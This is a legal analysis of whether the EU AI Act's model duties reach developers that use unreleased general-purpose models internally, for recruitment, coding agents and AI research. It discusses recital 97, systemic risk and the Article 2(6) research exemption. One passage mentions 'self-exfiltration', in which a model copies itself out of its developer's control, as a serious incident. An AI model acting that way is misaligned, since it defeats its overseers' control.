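Screening job applicants is rarely essential to a product, but it can affect people's rights. If a developer uses its own model to rank applications, the ranking affects an applicant in Dublin's rights to non-discrimination and data protection. In the Commission's view, the developer has then placed the model on the market.

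The developer would then have the model duties on top of those for recruitment software. If the model has systemic risk, using it to sort CVs would require the developer to test whether it can help someone build a weapon. The model duties have little to do with recruitment, and a developer could easily avoid them by using a different model for recruitment and keeping its strongest one for research.

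It is unclear how much a use must affect people's rights to lose the exemption. The recital requires that the use not affect people's rights, without limiting this to fundamental rights or serious effects. EU data protection law gives people rights whenever a company processes their personal data, and a model that summarises meetings or answers emails processes such data constantly. If that processing were enough to lose the exemption, hardly any office use would qualify, so a court would probably look for a use that changes someone's position for the worse or decides something about them, such as a rejected application, a dismissal or a blocked account.

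The employees who work with the model are natural persons too. A coding tool that records how quickly each programmer works and reports it to managers could affect the programmers' rights, even if the company uses the code only for experiments. The tool probably would not affect their rights without those reports.

Under the recital, the exemption is unavailable if the use affects people's rights, not merely if it might. The condition could be read more broadly, so that any use of a model with systemic risk affects rights. The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, and an accident or a theft could harm a great many people. On that reading, the exemption could hardly ever apply to such a model. The legislators may well have wanted that result, but they dealt with these models in the recital's next sentence, and reading "affected" this broadly is an indirect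 way to reach it.

The guidelines also narrow the recital by counting only the rights of people in the Union. If a developer screens applicants for its California offices and all of them live in California, it would not meet this part of the example.

### When the model does AI research

AI research is the internal use that worries safety researchers most, and "essential" is hardest to apply to it. The amount of research that models do is also changing quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

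Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, and that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day.

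Customers can't use a model without serving code, so a developer that has an unreleased model write this code is using the unreleased model for an essential process. The low success rate doesn't change this, because an unreliable assistant can still be used for essential work. It is less clear whether monitoring a training run is essential, because the model in training has no customers yet.

A regulator would argue that research is essential to the business of a company that sells AI models, because the company has to keep building new ones. The company would reply that its customers use the current model, which would run just as well if all research stopped. Much depends on whether "providing" a product includes developing it. Excluding development would mean that the engineers who design a car are not essential to providing it, which can't be right. But if all development is included,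 every failed experiment counts as essential.

A better test is whether the research is for a particular product. Once a developer has decided to sell a model and started its main training run, monitoring that run is part of making the product. Testing a hundred ideas for better training methods is less closely tied to a product, even if one of them ends up in a product two years later. The line between the two is not sharp, and a developer that uses the same agents for both kinds of work would find it hard to show that its own use does not count as placing on the market.

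If a court looked at the model's contribution instead of the process, OpenAI's figures would matter more. At 23%, the agents are useful, but researchers could work without them. At 46%, and perhaps much more next year, the company's release schedule may depend on them. A developer's use could therefore go from optional to essential without the developer deciding that it should. However, placing on the market is a single event, and the Act's deadlines run from its date. A company that reviewed its internal use in March and found that it did not count as placing on the market would have had to review it again by October, and could not easily identify the day the answer changed.

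The test works worst for the Dublin company as first described, which sells no access and publishes nothing. If it has no other products, it provides nothing to third parties, so none of its research can be essential in the recital's sense, even if the model does all of that research by itself. A developer could let each model design the next, keep them all in-house, and never meet the "essential" part of the Commission's example. If it also did not use the models in decisions about people, it would not meet the part about rights either.

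Few companies can do this for long, because training runs at this scale are expensive and investors eventually want revenue. Once the company sells something that the model helped to make, whether an app, a drug or a smaller model, the process behind that product may be essential. But by then the company may have trained several generations of models, and the Commission's example would have given the AI Office no basis for asking about them, even though a developer can automate its research just as fully without customers. The Act could cover such a developer only through the integration rule or the recital's next sentence, on models with systemic risk.

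## Whether models with systemic risk are always covered

In recital 97 of the AI Act, the sentence after the internal-process rule states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this ...", given their "potential significantly negative effects". At first reading, this seems to settle whether such models are covered even if they are never released. The Act presumes that the Dublin company's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is a model with systemic risk.

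Lawyers could read "always" in at least three ways:

- **Exception:** Developers can't use the internal-process rule for models with systemic risk. They still have duties only for models that they have placed on the market.
- **Independent rule:** The duties apply to every model with systemic risk, released or not.
- **Reminder:** The Act's other reliefs, above all the one for open-source models, do not extend to models with systemic risk.

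### An exception to the internal-process rule

The position of the sentence on systemic risk supports the exception reading. In a numbered copy of the AI Act's recital, it is sentence 13, directly after the internal-process rule in sentence 12, which follows the integration rule in sentence 11. The wording of sentences 12 and 13 also matches, since the duties "should in any case not apply" under sentence 12 and "should always" apply under sentence 13. The drafters did not add "however", which would have removed any doubt.

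The European Commission first read the sentence this way. In its questions and answers of December 2024, it restated the integration rule and exempted a model only if the model met the conditions of the internal-process rule and did not have systemic risk. It cited recital 97 for this, and the condition about systemic risk can only come from sentence 13. The Commission kept this answer when it updated the page in about March 2025.

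By July the condition about systemic risk had disappeared. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't discuss the sentence on systemic risk, and their example of internal use applies the same two tests to all general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. The Commission may have thought a special rule unnecessary, because elsewhere in the guidelines it quotes the integration rule without any exemption. It may also have changed its mind. Commentary is of little help. Pistillo quotes the internal-process rule in a footnote but stops just before the sentence on systemic risk.

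Suppose the Dublin company only lets its lawyers use the model to summarise old contracts. The company would be exempt if the model didn't carry systemic risk. Because the model does, the company isn't exempt on the exception reading, but it still has duties only if it has placed the model on the market. The Commission's example of internal use doesn't help a regulator show this, because the summaries are inessential and affect nobody's rights. The regulator would need either the broad reading of "placing on the market" or the integration rule.

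The Commission's 2024 answer relies on the integration rule, so the model duties apply once a developer builds a model with systemic risk into any tool, however trivial, that it puts into service for its own staff.

Reading models with systemic risk as an exception to the internal-use exemption also strengthens the inference that the drafters thought the Act covered some internal use. If it covered none, the exemption would change nothing, and they would have had no reason to take the most capable models out of it. The drafters' belief doesn't create a duty, but it makes it more plausible that "placing on the market" includes some internal use.

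### A rule that applies without release

The best argument for an independent rule is the wording, since "always" is unqualified. The drafters' stated reason, the potential for serious harm, also applies before release.

The way the Act classifies models also gives this reading some support. According to the European Commission, a model has systemic risk from the moment it meets the conditions in Article 51, and its provider must then comply with "the relevant obligations", the same phrase as in the recital. The main condition is based on the model's capabilities rather than on who can use it. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, which would be odd if every duty began with release.

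However, the independent rule conflicts with Article 2(1)(a), which makes placing on the market the only trigger for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. Article 55 doesn't support the rule either, because it binds only providers. The legislators wrote no separate trigger into the scope clause, the definition of "provider" or Article 55, though they could have.

The rest of recital 97 is also inconsistent with reading the sentence on systemic risk as an independent rule. Under an earlier sentence, the duties of model providers "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". The sentence after the one on systemic risk excludes models from the definition while their developers use them only for research, development and prototyping before release. If "always" had no limits, it would override both sentences, as well as the research exemption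 in Article 2(6), which applies regardless of how capable a model is. Under *Nilsson*, a recital can't override an article.

The word "relevant" also counts against an independent rule, because it most naturally refers to obligations that the articles already impose, and the articles impose them only on providers. Someone defending the independent rule could reply that "relevant" only leaves out duties that make no sense for an unreleased model, such as giving integration instructions to customers. But developers would then have to guess which duties remain, and if they guessed wrong they could be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU courts expect rules backed by penalties to be clear enough for companies to know what they have to do.

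The Commission doesn't seem to believe in an independent rule either. When the duties took effect in August 2025, it expected notifications from companies that had trained, were training or planned to train models with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market". It would not have needed that qualification if the duties applied to every such model. Recital 114 also assumes that the models will be released. It says the duties should apply whether a model "is provided" alone or inside a product, and that developers should evaluate the model "prior to its first placing on the market".

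A court is therefore unlikely to treat the sentence as an independent rule. It could still use the sentence to choose between two plausible meanings of "placing on the market", and the word "always" would support the one that covers more models with systemic risk.

### A reminder about open-source models

The reminder reading doesn't conflict with any article. The Act exempts developers of free open-source models from the documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) deny both exemptions to models with systemic risk. On this reading, recital 97 states the same principle in general terms, and "always" means "regardless of how the developer releases the model". That would also explain why the drafters didn't begin the recital's sentence on these models with "however".

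Recital 97 never mentions open-source models, which weakens this reading. Recitals 102 and 103 deal with them. It would be strange for the sentence to refer to an exception that comes later but not to the one directly before it.

If the sentence is a general reminder that reliefs don't extend to models with systemic risk, it should also cover the internal-process rule, which is itself a relief. The result is then the same as if the sentence were an exception to that rule. The results differ only if a court limits the reminder to reliefs in the articles. The Dublin company could then rely on the internal-process rule for its contract summaries even though its model has systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the drafters' concern about serious harm.

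The best of the three readings treats the sentence as an exception. This reading gives the sentence a purpose, fits where the sentence appears, and doesn't require the recital to override an article. But it doesn't make a company the provider of a model it has never placed on the market.

### Whether an unreleased model can pose systemic risk

A developer might try a different argument: a model that nobody outside the company can use poses no systemic risk, so the sentence doesn't apply to it. Article 3(65), which the European Commission quotes in full in its guidelines, defines systemic risk through four elements:

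1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market.
3. This impact results either from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
4. The risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build on the model to the final users.

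An unreleased model can easily have high-impact capabilities, since it may be the most advanced model in existence. It has almost no reach, but the definition of systemic risk doesn't require reach if serious harm is foreseeable.

The harm also has to affect the Union market, but the model doesn't have to be on that market. If criminals stole the Dublin company's model and used it to shut down European payment systems, the effect on the market would be enormous, even though the company had never sold access. In its guidelines, the Commission treats both the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control, as serious incidents, and both can happen before release.

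The developer's best argument is that the risk does not spread through the value chain, because no other company builds on an unreleased model. But the definition only requires that the risk *can* spread. If the company uses the model to write code for its products, or to produce training data for a smaller model that it sells, faults in the unreleased model can reach customers. The argument is stronger for a company that sells nothing. Its model could still do harm if someone stole it, but a thief would not normally count as part of the value chain.

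*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives the developer some further support. In finance, Carey explains, systemic risk means that one institution's failure spreads through the whole financial system. The AI Act's concept is wider, and many of the risks it covers come from how a model interacts with society, for example by weakening democratic processes or reinforcing inequality. A model that only a few hundred employees use will do little of this. But these are only some of the risks the Act covers, and theft or loss of control doesn't depend on having many users.

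In its detailed answers from 2024, the European Commission writes that the most advanced models may pose systemic risks because they push the state of the art, and that reach is one of the reasons why a weaker model may pose them too. In its FAQ, as it read in April 2026, the Commission also writes that powerful models "that are widely used could also pose systemic risks". A developer could quote this to argue that the risk depends on wide use, but it comes from a short introduction for the general public, which is less detailed than the 2024 answers.

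Recital 110 is better evidence, and it mostly supports the regulator's position. It states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise along the model's entire lifecycle. That includes development, when the model normally has no outside users. The recital lists release strategy as only one of many factors that influence the risk.

The examples in the EU AI Act's recital also include models "training other models", as Pistillo points out. This is close to what the Dublin company does when it uses its model to design and test the next one. Another example is an event that sets off a "chain reaction" and affects an entire city or community. Neither example requires the developer to have released the model.

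Under Recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach. High-impact capabilities are similarly enough under Article 51, which does not require anyone to show separately that the risk can spread along the value chain.

Under Article 52(2), a company can contest the classification by showing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". It can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission places the burden of proof on the company. It can also argue that the model poses no systemic risks despite its advanced capabilities. The Commission does not accept safeguards as support for this second argument, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider has to manage.

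Like a safeguard, keeping a model in-house makes some kinds of harm less likely without changing what the model can do, and the company can quickly reverse the decision. The Commission would therefore probably reject the argument that an unreleased model has no systemic risk. A court might take that argument more seriously, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions the value chain and, unlike recitals 110 and 111, is binding.

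Even if the developer loses this argument, the Act doesn't automatically cover its model. The systemic-risk classification determines how strict a provider's duties are, but those duties apply only if the developer counts as a provider.

### The argument from purpose

The recital's reference to serious harm leads to a broader argument for covering the most capable models, based on the Act's purpose. Pistillo points out that the Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, including systems built on narrow and fairly weak models. If the Act excluded unreleased general-purpose models and the internal systems built on them, it would cover the weaker technology and leave out the more dangerous one. Pistillo argues that this would clash with the Act's purpose and distort its enforcement.

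The comparison exaggerates the problem, because excluding a model from the Act doesn't exclude the system that contains it. If one company ranks job applicants with a small, specialised model and another does so with an unreleased frontier model, both must meet the duties for recruitment software. The second company escapes only the additional duties for the model.

For the Dublin coding tool, however, those additional duties are almost the only ones that matter. Without them, nothing would require the company to test the model inside the tool for dangerous capabilities. Carey sees a related gap for released models. He argues that the Act recognises systemic risk in models but deals with it poorly in the systems where the harm occurs, because many of those systems don't count as high-risk. If the Act excluded unreleased models, their developers would benefit from gaps in the rules for both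 models and systems.

The exclusion would also create a bad incentive. A company that releases its second-best model has to assess and reduce that model's risks, but it would have no such duty for the better model it uses only internally. The stronger the unreleased model, the more the company could gain from using it in-house and postponing its release.

The main reply is that the legislators may have accepted this result. Pistillo himself cites a 2024 commentary by Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for AI systems. If the legislators wanted lighter rules for models, it would make sense for fewer events to trigger them. An introductory note to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls it "product safety legislation at heart", and such laws usually apply when a company supplies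 a product to someone else.

The Act's statement of purpose can be cited on both sides, so it doesn't settle the matter. In the adopted text published by the Council of the EU (2024), the first recital describes a uniform framework for the "development" of AI as well as its sale and use, which suggests that the legislators cared about what happens before release. But the recital refers to the development of AI systems rather than models, and it gives the functioning of the internal market as the Act's purpose.

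The reply is more convincing for ordinary general-purpose models than for those with systemic risk. "Light" fairly describes the paperwork under Article 53, but not the testing and security measures under Article 55. A reduced trigger is also harder to justify for models that the drafters wanted to "always" be subject to the rules. Still, the articles use the same trigger for both groups, which an argument from purpose can't change.

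However, a court can use the Act's purpose to choose between plausible readings of an unclear text. The argument from purpose is therefore most useful where the text already mentions internal use, as in the integration rule's reference to systems that a developer puts into service.

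## A developer's own model inside its own system

Companies that use their own model in-house usually build a tool around it. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" once its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. The duties for models then apply "in addition to those for AI systems".

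The rule clearly covers a public chatbot. Whether it also covers a tool for the developer's own staff depends on what "put into service" means. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as the provider supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" (European Union, 2024). A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital that has ordered a diagnostic tool.

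The European Commission repeats the integration rule in section 3.1.3 of its 2025 guidelines and adds a related case. A developer supplies a model to another company outside the Union, and that company builds it into a system that it puts into service in the Union. The Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market, so that "all general-purpose AI models used in the Union" comply with the Act. Nobody has supplied the model on its own in the Union, so the Commission relies entirely on what happens to the system. It would presumably reason the same way about a developer's own tool, although its example involves two companies.

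### The argument from integration

Pistillo considers the integration rule a more persuasive basis for covering unreleased models than the broad reading of "placing on the market". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To get useful work out of a general-purpose model, a company has to build a system around it.
2. When the company makes this system available to its staff in the Union, it puts the system into service.
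3. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has put a system containing it into service.
4. The company is therefore the provider of a model on the market, and the model duties apply.

This argument starts from putting into service, which expressly includes own use, and then moves from the system to the model. Unlike the broad reading, it doesn't require treating a company's employees as part of a market. It also keeps the two triggers for systems distinct, whereas the broad reading would make them nearly identical.

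Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, used this argument to reject the view that internal models fall outside the Act. It also stated that deploying "an AI model or system" inside a company triggers the Act. Pistillo mentions only systems in the corresponding sentence of the 2026 chapter, which is more accurate because the argument does not work for a model without a system around it.

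### Whether a staff tool is a system

A chat window for staff makes the model part of a system on almost any reading, because recital 97 gives a user interface as an example of a component that does this. A coding agent has further components that let it open files, run programs and read the results. Pistillo also cites the Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system, under which all systems need hardware and software, including interfaces for input and output.

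Most useful work requires at least this much. A model meant to automate AI research needs computing power, access to the company's code and permission to run experiments, and the developer has to build all of this around the network. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its own Gemini models. According to the company, AlphaEvolve made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of AlphaEvolve's own models. The first premise is therefore strongest for the kind of internal use that most worries safety researchers.

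It is less certain that a company has put a system into service when it gives its staff only an API. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways to place a *model* on the market, which suggests that an API alone provides access to a model, not a system. A developer that gives its researchers an internal API could therefore argue that it has not put any system into service. But the researchers would soon write programs that send the model tasks and act on the answers, and those programs would probably make the model part of a system. Once the company lets other employees use such a program, it would find it hard to deny that it has put a system into service.

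A script that sends the model a batch of questions and stores the answers is a borderline case of an AI system. It has an input and an output, but if that were enough, running any model would create a system, and the Act's distinction between models and systems would matter only for models that nobody runs. A court would probably require more than the minimum software needed to run the model.

Pistillo accepts that a model outside any system in service would not be covered before its release, but thinks this gap is small. It may still include some important work. For example, a developer that uses an unreleased model to write training data for a smaller one may need little more than the overnight script. The Commission's example of internal processes covers this use better than the integration rule does, because the example depends on what the work is for, not on whether there is a system.

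### Whether a general tool has an intended purpose

Article 3(11) requires the company to supply the system "for its intended purpose". As Pistillo quotes it, Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider intends, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider", which includes instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An AI research assistant for staff has no sales material and may not have a manual. The company could argue that it has not specified a purpose, so it cannot have supplied the tool for one.

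This argument is weak. Pistillo replies that if a provider means to use a system internally, that use is arguably its intended purpose. A company that gives its programmers a coding agent obviously means them to write code with it, and an email announcing the tool would probably be enough to show this. If a system without a manual didn't count as put into service, companies could avoid even the duties for high-risk systems by not writing one.

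The purpose doesn't have to be narrow either. Recital 100 describes general-purpose AI systems, which can serve a variety of purposes because of the model inside them. The European Commission says in its FAQ that people can use such systems directly or embed them in other systems. If a broad purpose didn't count, even a company that supplied a general assistant to a thousand customers would not be putting it into service.

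The rest of the second premise is easy to accept, because a company can be both the provider and the deployer of a system. Parliament and Council assumed this in recital 31 of the EU's 2026 amending law, which refers to providers and "their deployers within the same undertaking".

The date a system is put into service can be harder to establish. Under the Blue Guide, which Pistillo quotes, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose. A finished tool that nobody has used is not yet in service, and one that a few engineers are still testing may not be either.

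### How much a recital can do

The third premise is the weakest, because the integration rule is in a recital. It is a deeming rule, meaning it treats something as having happened whether or not it did, and legislators normally put such rules in the articles. The definition of "downstream provider" in Article 3(68) does cover companies that build their own model into their own system, but it doesn't make such a company the provider of a model or treat the model as placed on the market.

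The recital hardly matters for a system that outsiders use. A chatbot's customers use the model through the chatbot, so the recital only clarifies that supplying the product also supplies the model inside it. The same is true of a system that a developer builds for a single hospital. But when a developer builds a tool for its own staff, nobody else receives anything, and whether the Act covers the model may depend entirely on the recital.

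A court could avoid the difficulty by limiting the rule to systems that reach someone outside the developer. "Put into service" would still have a function, because it would cover the hospital's system, which the developer never offered to anyone else. But Article 3(11) defines the term to include own use, and nothing in the recital suggests a narrower meaning. The recital's next sentence exempts some purely internal processes, which also suggests that its drafters had a company's own use in mind.

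The developer can also point to the word "continue". Under the recital, the model duties "should continue to apply" after integration, and duties can only continue if they applied before. On this reading, the rule covers only models already on the market and confirms that their providers can't escape the duties by building the models into systems. This explains "continue" but not the rest of the sentence. If the model were already on the market, the drafters wouldn't have needed to consider it placed there, and they wouldn't have used "therefore" to present the duties as a result.

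Pistillo relies on *Casa Fleischhandels* and treats the recital as an aid to interpreting Article 3, which defines placing on the market. This argument depends on what "supply" means in Article 3(10). If a company can supply a model to itself, as it can supply itself with a system under Article 3(11), the recital can be used to choose between two possible meanings. If supply in Article 3(10) requires an outside recipient, the recital contradicts the article and the developer wins.

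The developer's main argument for the stricter meaning is that the scope clause, Article 2(1)(a), lists putting into service for systems but not for models. The integration rule would in practice undo that difference, because almost all useful work requires a system, and so nearly every model that a company uses in-house would come under the Act by being put into service. Pistillo raises the possibility, which he calls speculative, that the legislators saw no need to list putting into service for models because models usually enter service inside systems. That is plausible, but the integration rule is in a recital, which would be an odd place for such a large change to the Act's scope.

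The argument from integration is still stronger than the broad reading, because the legislators wrote a sentence about this situation and the Commission has adopted it. A court could accept the argument without stretching the word "supply" much further than Article 3(11) already does. But it could also decide that companies facing large fines are entitled to find the trigger for their obligations in an article, so the outcome is hard to predict.

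### Whether the next sentence takes the rule back

If the integration rule covers a developer's own use, the internal-process rule may cancel much of its effect. The internal-process rule comes directly after it and exempts inessential and harmless internal uses from the model duties "in any case".

A regulator could argue that the integration rule applies to models inside systems, and the exemption only to models that a company uses without a system. But companies rarely use a model without a system, so the exemption would then apply to almost nothing. The words "in any case" also make more sense if the exemption overrides the rule before it.

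The Commission's guidelines also fit this reading better. If every internal tool placed its model on the market, the Commission would hardly have needed a separate example for internal processes that are essential or affect people's rights. However, the Commission states in its FAQ that internal use counts as placing on the market "at least if" it meets one of these two conditions, which implies that other internal uses may count too, though it does not name any.

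Under the better reading of recital 97, the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the integration rule applies to them in full. The table shows the result for five internal uses. Its last column assumes that the integration rule does not cover own use and that the narrow reading of "placing on the market" is correct.

| Internal use | No exemption for models inside systems | Exemption applies | Model has systemic risk, so no exemption | Integration rule doesn't reach own use |
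|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tool that summarises old contracts | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Agent for early research not tied to a product | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Agent that writes code for a customer product | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Experiments on the bare network | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

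The research agent could also fall under the separate exemption for scientific research, whatever the integration rule means.

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the exemption therefore brings the integration rule close to the Commission's example of internal processes. The rule still matters because, unlike the example, it explicitly treats internal use as placing on the market. It matters much more for a model with systemic risk, because a single chat tool for the legal department would be enough to trigger the duties in Article 55.

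### Models "put into service"

Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, but two of the Act's exclusions also apply the term to models. Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models" developed specifically, and "put into service" solely, for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

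This wording helps a regulator because an exclusion normally removes something that the law would otherwise cover. If putting a model into service never had legal consequences, the law would not need to exclude models put into service for research. The integration rule could also explain the wording. Under that rule, a model enters service when the system containing it does, so the legislators could write loosely about putting "models" into service without adding a new trigger. On this view, the exclusions and the recital support each other.

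A developer can explain Article 2(8) more simply. The article mentions both AI systems and AI models, but "put into service" can be read as applying only to systems, while "placed on the market" applies to both. Recital 25 gives this reading some support, because when it describes how the Act starts to apply after product research, it refers to an AI *system* that a company places on the market or puts into service as a result, and does not mention models.

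This explanation doesn't work for Article 2(6), where putting into service is the only event. On a strict reading, no model could meet the condition, so the reference to models would have no effect. The developer would have to concede that the drafting is careless. Another sign of careless drafting is that Article 2(6) refers to "AI models" in general, while the scope clause covers only general-purpose ones.

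Relying on this wording also has a drawback for the developer. To claim the research exclusion for its model, the developer has to accept that a model can be put into service in some sense. A regulator could then ask why the term should have that meaning in the exclusion but not in the integration rule.

Neither side can prove much from Article 2(6). An exclusion can't bring a model within the Act if the scope clause leaves it out, and legislators often add exclusions to be safe. But Article 2(6) is binding, unlike recital 97, and it shows that the legislators did not always reserve "putting into service" for systems. That makes it slightly easier for a court to accept the integration rule as explaining the articles.

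### A coding agent for 500 employees in Paris

Suppose a French developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and builds a coding agent around it. The agent can read the company's code, change it and run tests. On 1 February 2027, after a short trial, the company gives the agent to its 500 employees in Paris. Nobody else can use the agent or the model, and all the servers are in France.

The agent is a system, because it combines the model with an interface and other software. Its intended purpose is to write and test code. When the employees start using it for their work, the company puts it into service for its own use in the Union. The number of employees makes no legal difference, although the company would find it harder to present daily use by 500 people as a trial than use by five.

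If the integration rule covers own use, the company places the model on the market on the same day. On the better reading of recital 97, the internal-process exemption is not available for models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that this model has systemic risk because its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. For a model without systemic risk, the exemption might apply if all 500 employees worked on early research or internal tools. It would not apply if some used the agent to write code for an app that the company sells, since that work is essential to the app.

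The company would have hardly any duties for the agent as a system, but it would still have the duties in Articles 53 and 55 for the model. These include publishing a summary of the training content, which the European Commission expects for every model placed on the market. The public could learn from this summary about a model that the company had meant to keep secret.

Small changes to the facts can matter:

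- **The agent runs on a bought model.** If another company has already placed the model on the Union market, its provider has the model duties. The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that an employer doesn't become a model's provider by giving its staff licences for it.
- **The employees work for a subsidiary.** The developer then supplies the agent to a separate company, which is the deployer. That is also putting into service, so the integration rule gives the same result and the corporate structure matters much less than under the narrow reading of "placing on the market".
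- **The company replaces the model.** A further-trained version is still the same model in the Commission's view. A model from a new large training run is a different one, and the company would place it on the market when the employees first use the agent with it, even if the agent looks exactly the same to them.
- **The employees started using the agent in June 2025.** The model would count as an older one, and the company would have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

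If the AI Office opened a case, the company's strongest defence would be that Article 2(1)(a) covers only models placed on the market, that it has supplied its model to nobody, and that a recital cannot change either point. It would probably spend little time arguing that its agent isn't a system or has no purpose. If a court accepted this main defence, the company would have no model duties until it released the model, however much its employees relied on the agent.

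## The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6)

Even if a court accepts that the Dublin company placed its model on the market when it gave its programmers a coding tool built on that model, the company could still try to show that the model is a research tool. Article 2(6) exempts from the entire Act "AI systems or AI models, including their output ...".

Unlike the internal-process rule, this exclusion is in an article, so it is binding. It also has no exception for models with systemic risk. A company that met the conditions would not have to assess its model's risks, report incidents or tell the AI Office that the model exists, even if the model were the most capable in the world. According to Pistillo, Article 2(6) arguably raises the most interesting open question about internal deployment. Most of the exclusion's conditions are strict, but the Act doesn't define "scientific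 research and development", and AI companies describe much of their internal work as research.

### How the exclusion came into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exclusion for research. The Council added one in its negotiating position of December 2022. The wording was almost the same as in the final Act, but it covered only AI systems. Models were added during the negotiations with Parliament. A later draft, hosted online by the software company Algolia, numbers the paragraph 5a and refers to "AI systems and models".

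This history may explain why the final text refers to models "put into service", although the Act defines that term only for systems. The negotiators probably added models to a sentence about systems without changing the verb. If so, the wording is even weaker evidence that putting a model into service has legal consequences of its own.

The legislators explained in recital 25 that the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research and development. A developer can argue for a broad reading of the exemption because Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and courts read EU laws in line with the Charter. A regulator can reply that EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly, and that this one removes every duty in the Act instead of easing some of them.

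### One purpose, from training to use

Article 2(6) joins development and use with "and", so research has to be the purpose of both. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, an article in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, work through the four possible combinations:

| Purpose of development | Purpose of use | Does the exclusion apply? |
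|---|---|---|
| Only research | Only research | Yes |
| Only research | Not only research | No |
| Not only research | Only research | Unclear |
| Not only research | Not only research | No |

As an example of the unclear case, Meszaros and colleagues describe a team that builds a system to screen patients, changes its mind, and uses the system only for research on medical images. The wording of Article 2(6) doesn't exclude that system, but they find this result illogical. They see a clearer case in a university that buys a company's finished lung cancer system and uses it only for research. That system isn't excluded, because the company developed it for diagnosis.

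AI developers could easily face the unclear case. A company might train a model as a product, decide that it is too dangerous or too expensive to release, and keep it for its own researchers. If the company decided this after training, the wording suggests that the exemption does not apply, since the company did not develop the model for research. If it decided during training, it has a better argument for the exemption, although it would have to explain why the work it had already done for a product no longer counts.

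"Sole" means that a single other use is enough to lose the exclusion. The Dublin company's model writes code for ordinary tools as well as for experiments, so it does not qualify, even if it spends most of its time on experiments. Pistillo refers here to the legal scholar Michèle Finck, whose article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) examines how much room the Act leaves for research.

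A general-purpose model can have research as its sole purpose, because its purpose is what the developer intends, not everything the model could do. For example, a university might train a large language model only to study how such models learn. The developer would need evidence of that purpose, such as training plans and strict limits on who can use the model and for what.

Public release would normally end the exclusion. Before the Act was final, Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that a public release hardly ever has research as its only purpose, because people who download a model can use it for whatever they like.

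It is less clear what happens when researchers discover that their model has commercial value. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the model would lose the exclusion retroactively, or whether its developer could never use it outside research. The most natural answer is that the exclusion ends when the other use begins, because the model met every condition until then. But if a company planned the commercial use from the start, its model never qualified, and a regulator would struggle to prove that plan.

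Meszaros and colleagues warn that companies could label early product work as research to delay the costs of compliance. They also see a risk that regulators would bring much ordinary academic work under the Act if they treated every industry partner as proof of a commercial purpose. Many researchers can't tell whether their work will have applications, and some public funders require them to work with companies before any application is in sight.

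The Act can apply to a foreign system because people use its output in the Union. The words "including their output" prevent a research model from losing its exemption in this way. A biologist can therefore publish protein structures predicted by a research model without creating any duties for the model's developer. But a company can't turn a general-purpose model into a research model by publishing scientific results from it.

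### A research system built on a general model

A developer may train a model for many uses and then build a system around it solely for scientific work. Pistillo suggests that the exclusion could then cover the system but not the model, because Article 2(6) refers to AI systems *or* AI models. A different chapter of the same commentary takes another view. The "or" is weak evidence for this reading, since both the draft numbered 5a and recital 25 have "and" instead. But excluding only the system is sensible, because the Act regulates systems and models separately, and each should have to meet the conditions for exclusion itself.

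Excluding the system makes little difference to the developer's duties, because the Act imposes almost no duties on research tools anyway. But the developer could argue that a system outside the Act can't trigger the integration rule, which would otherwise treat the model as placed on the market.

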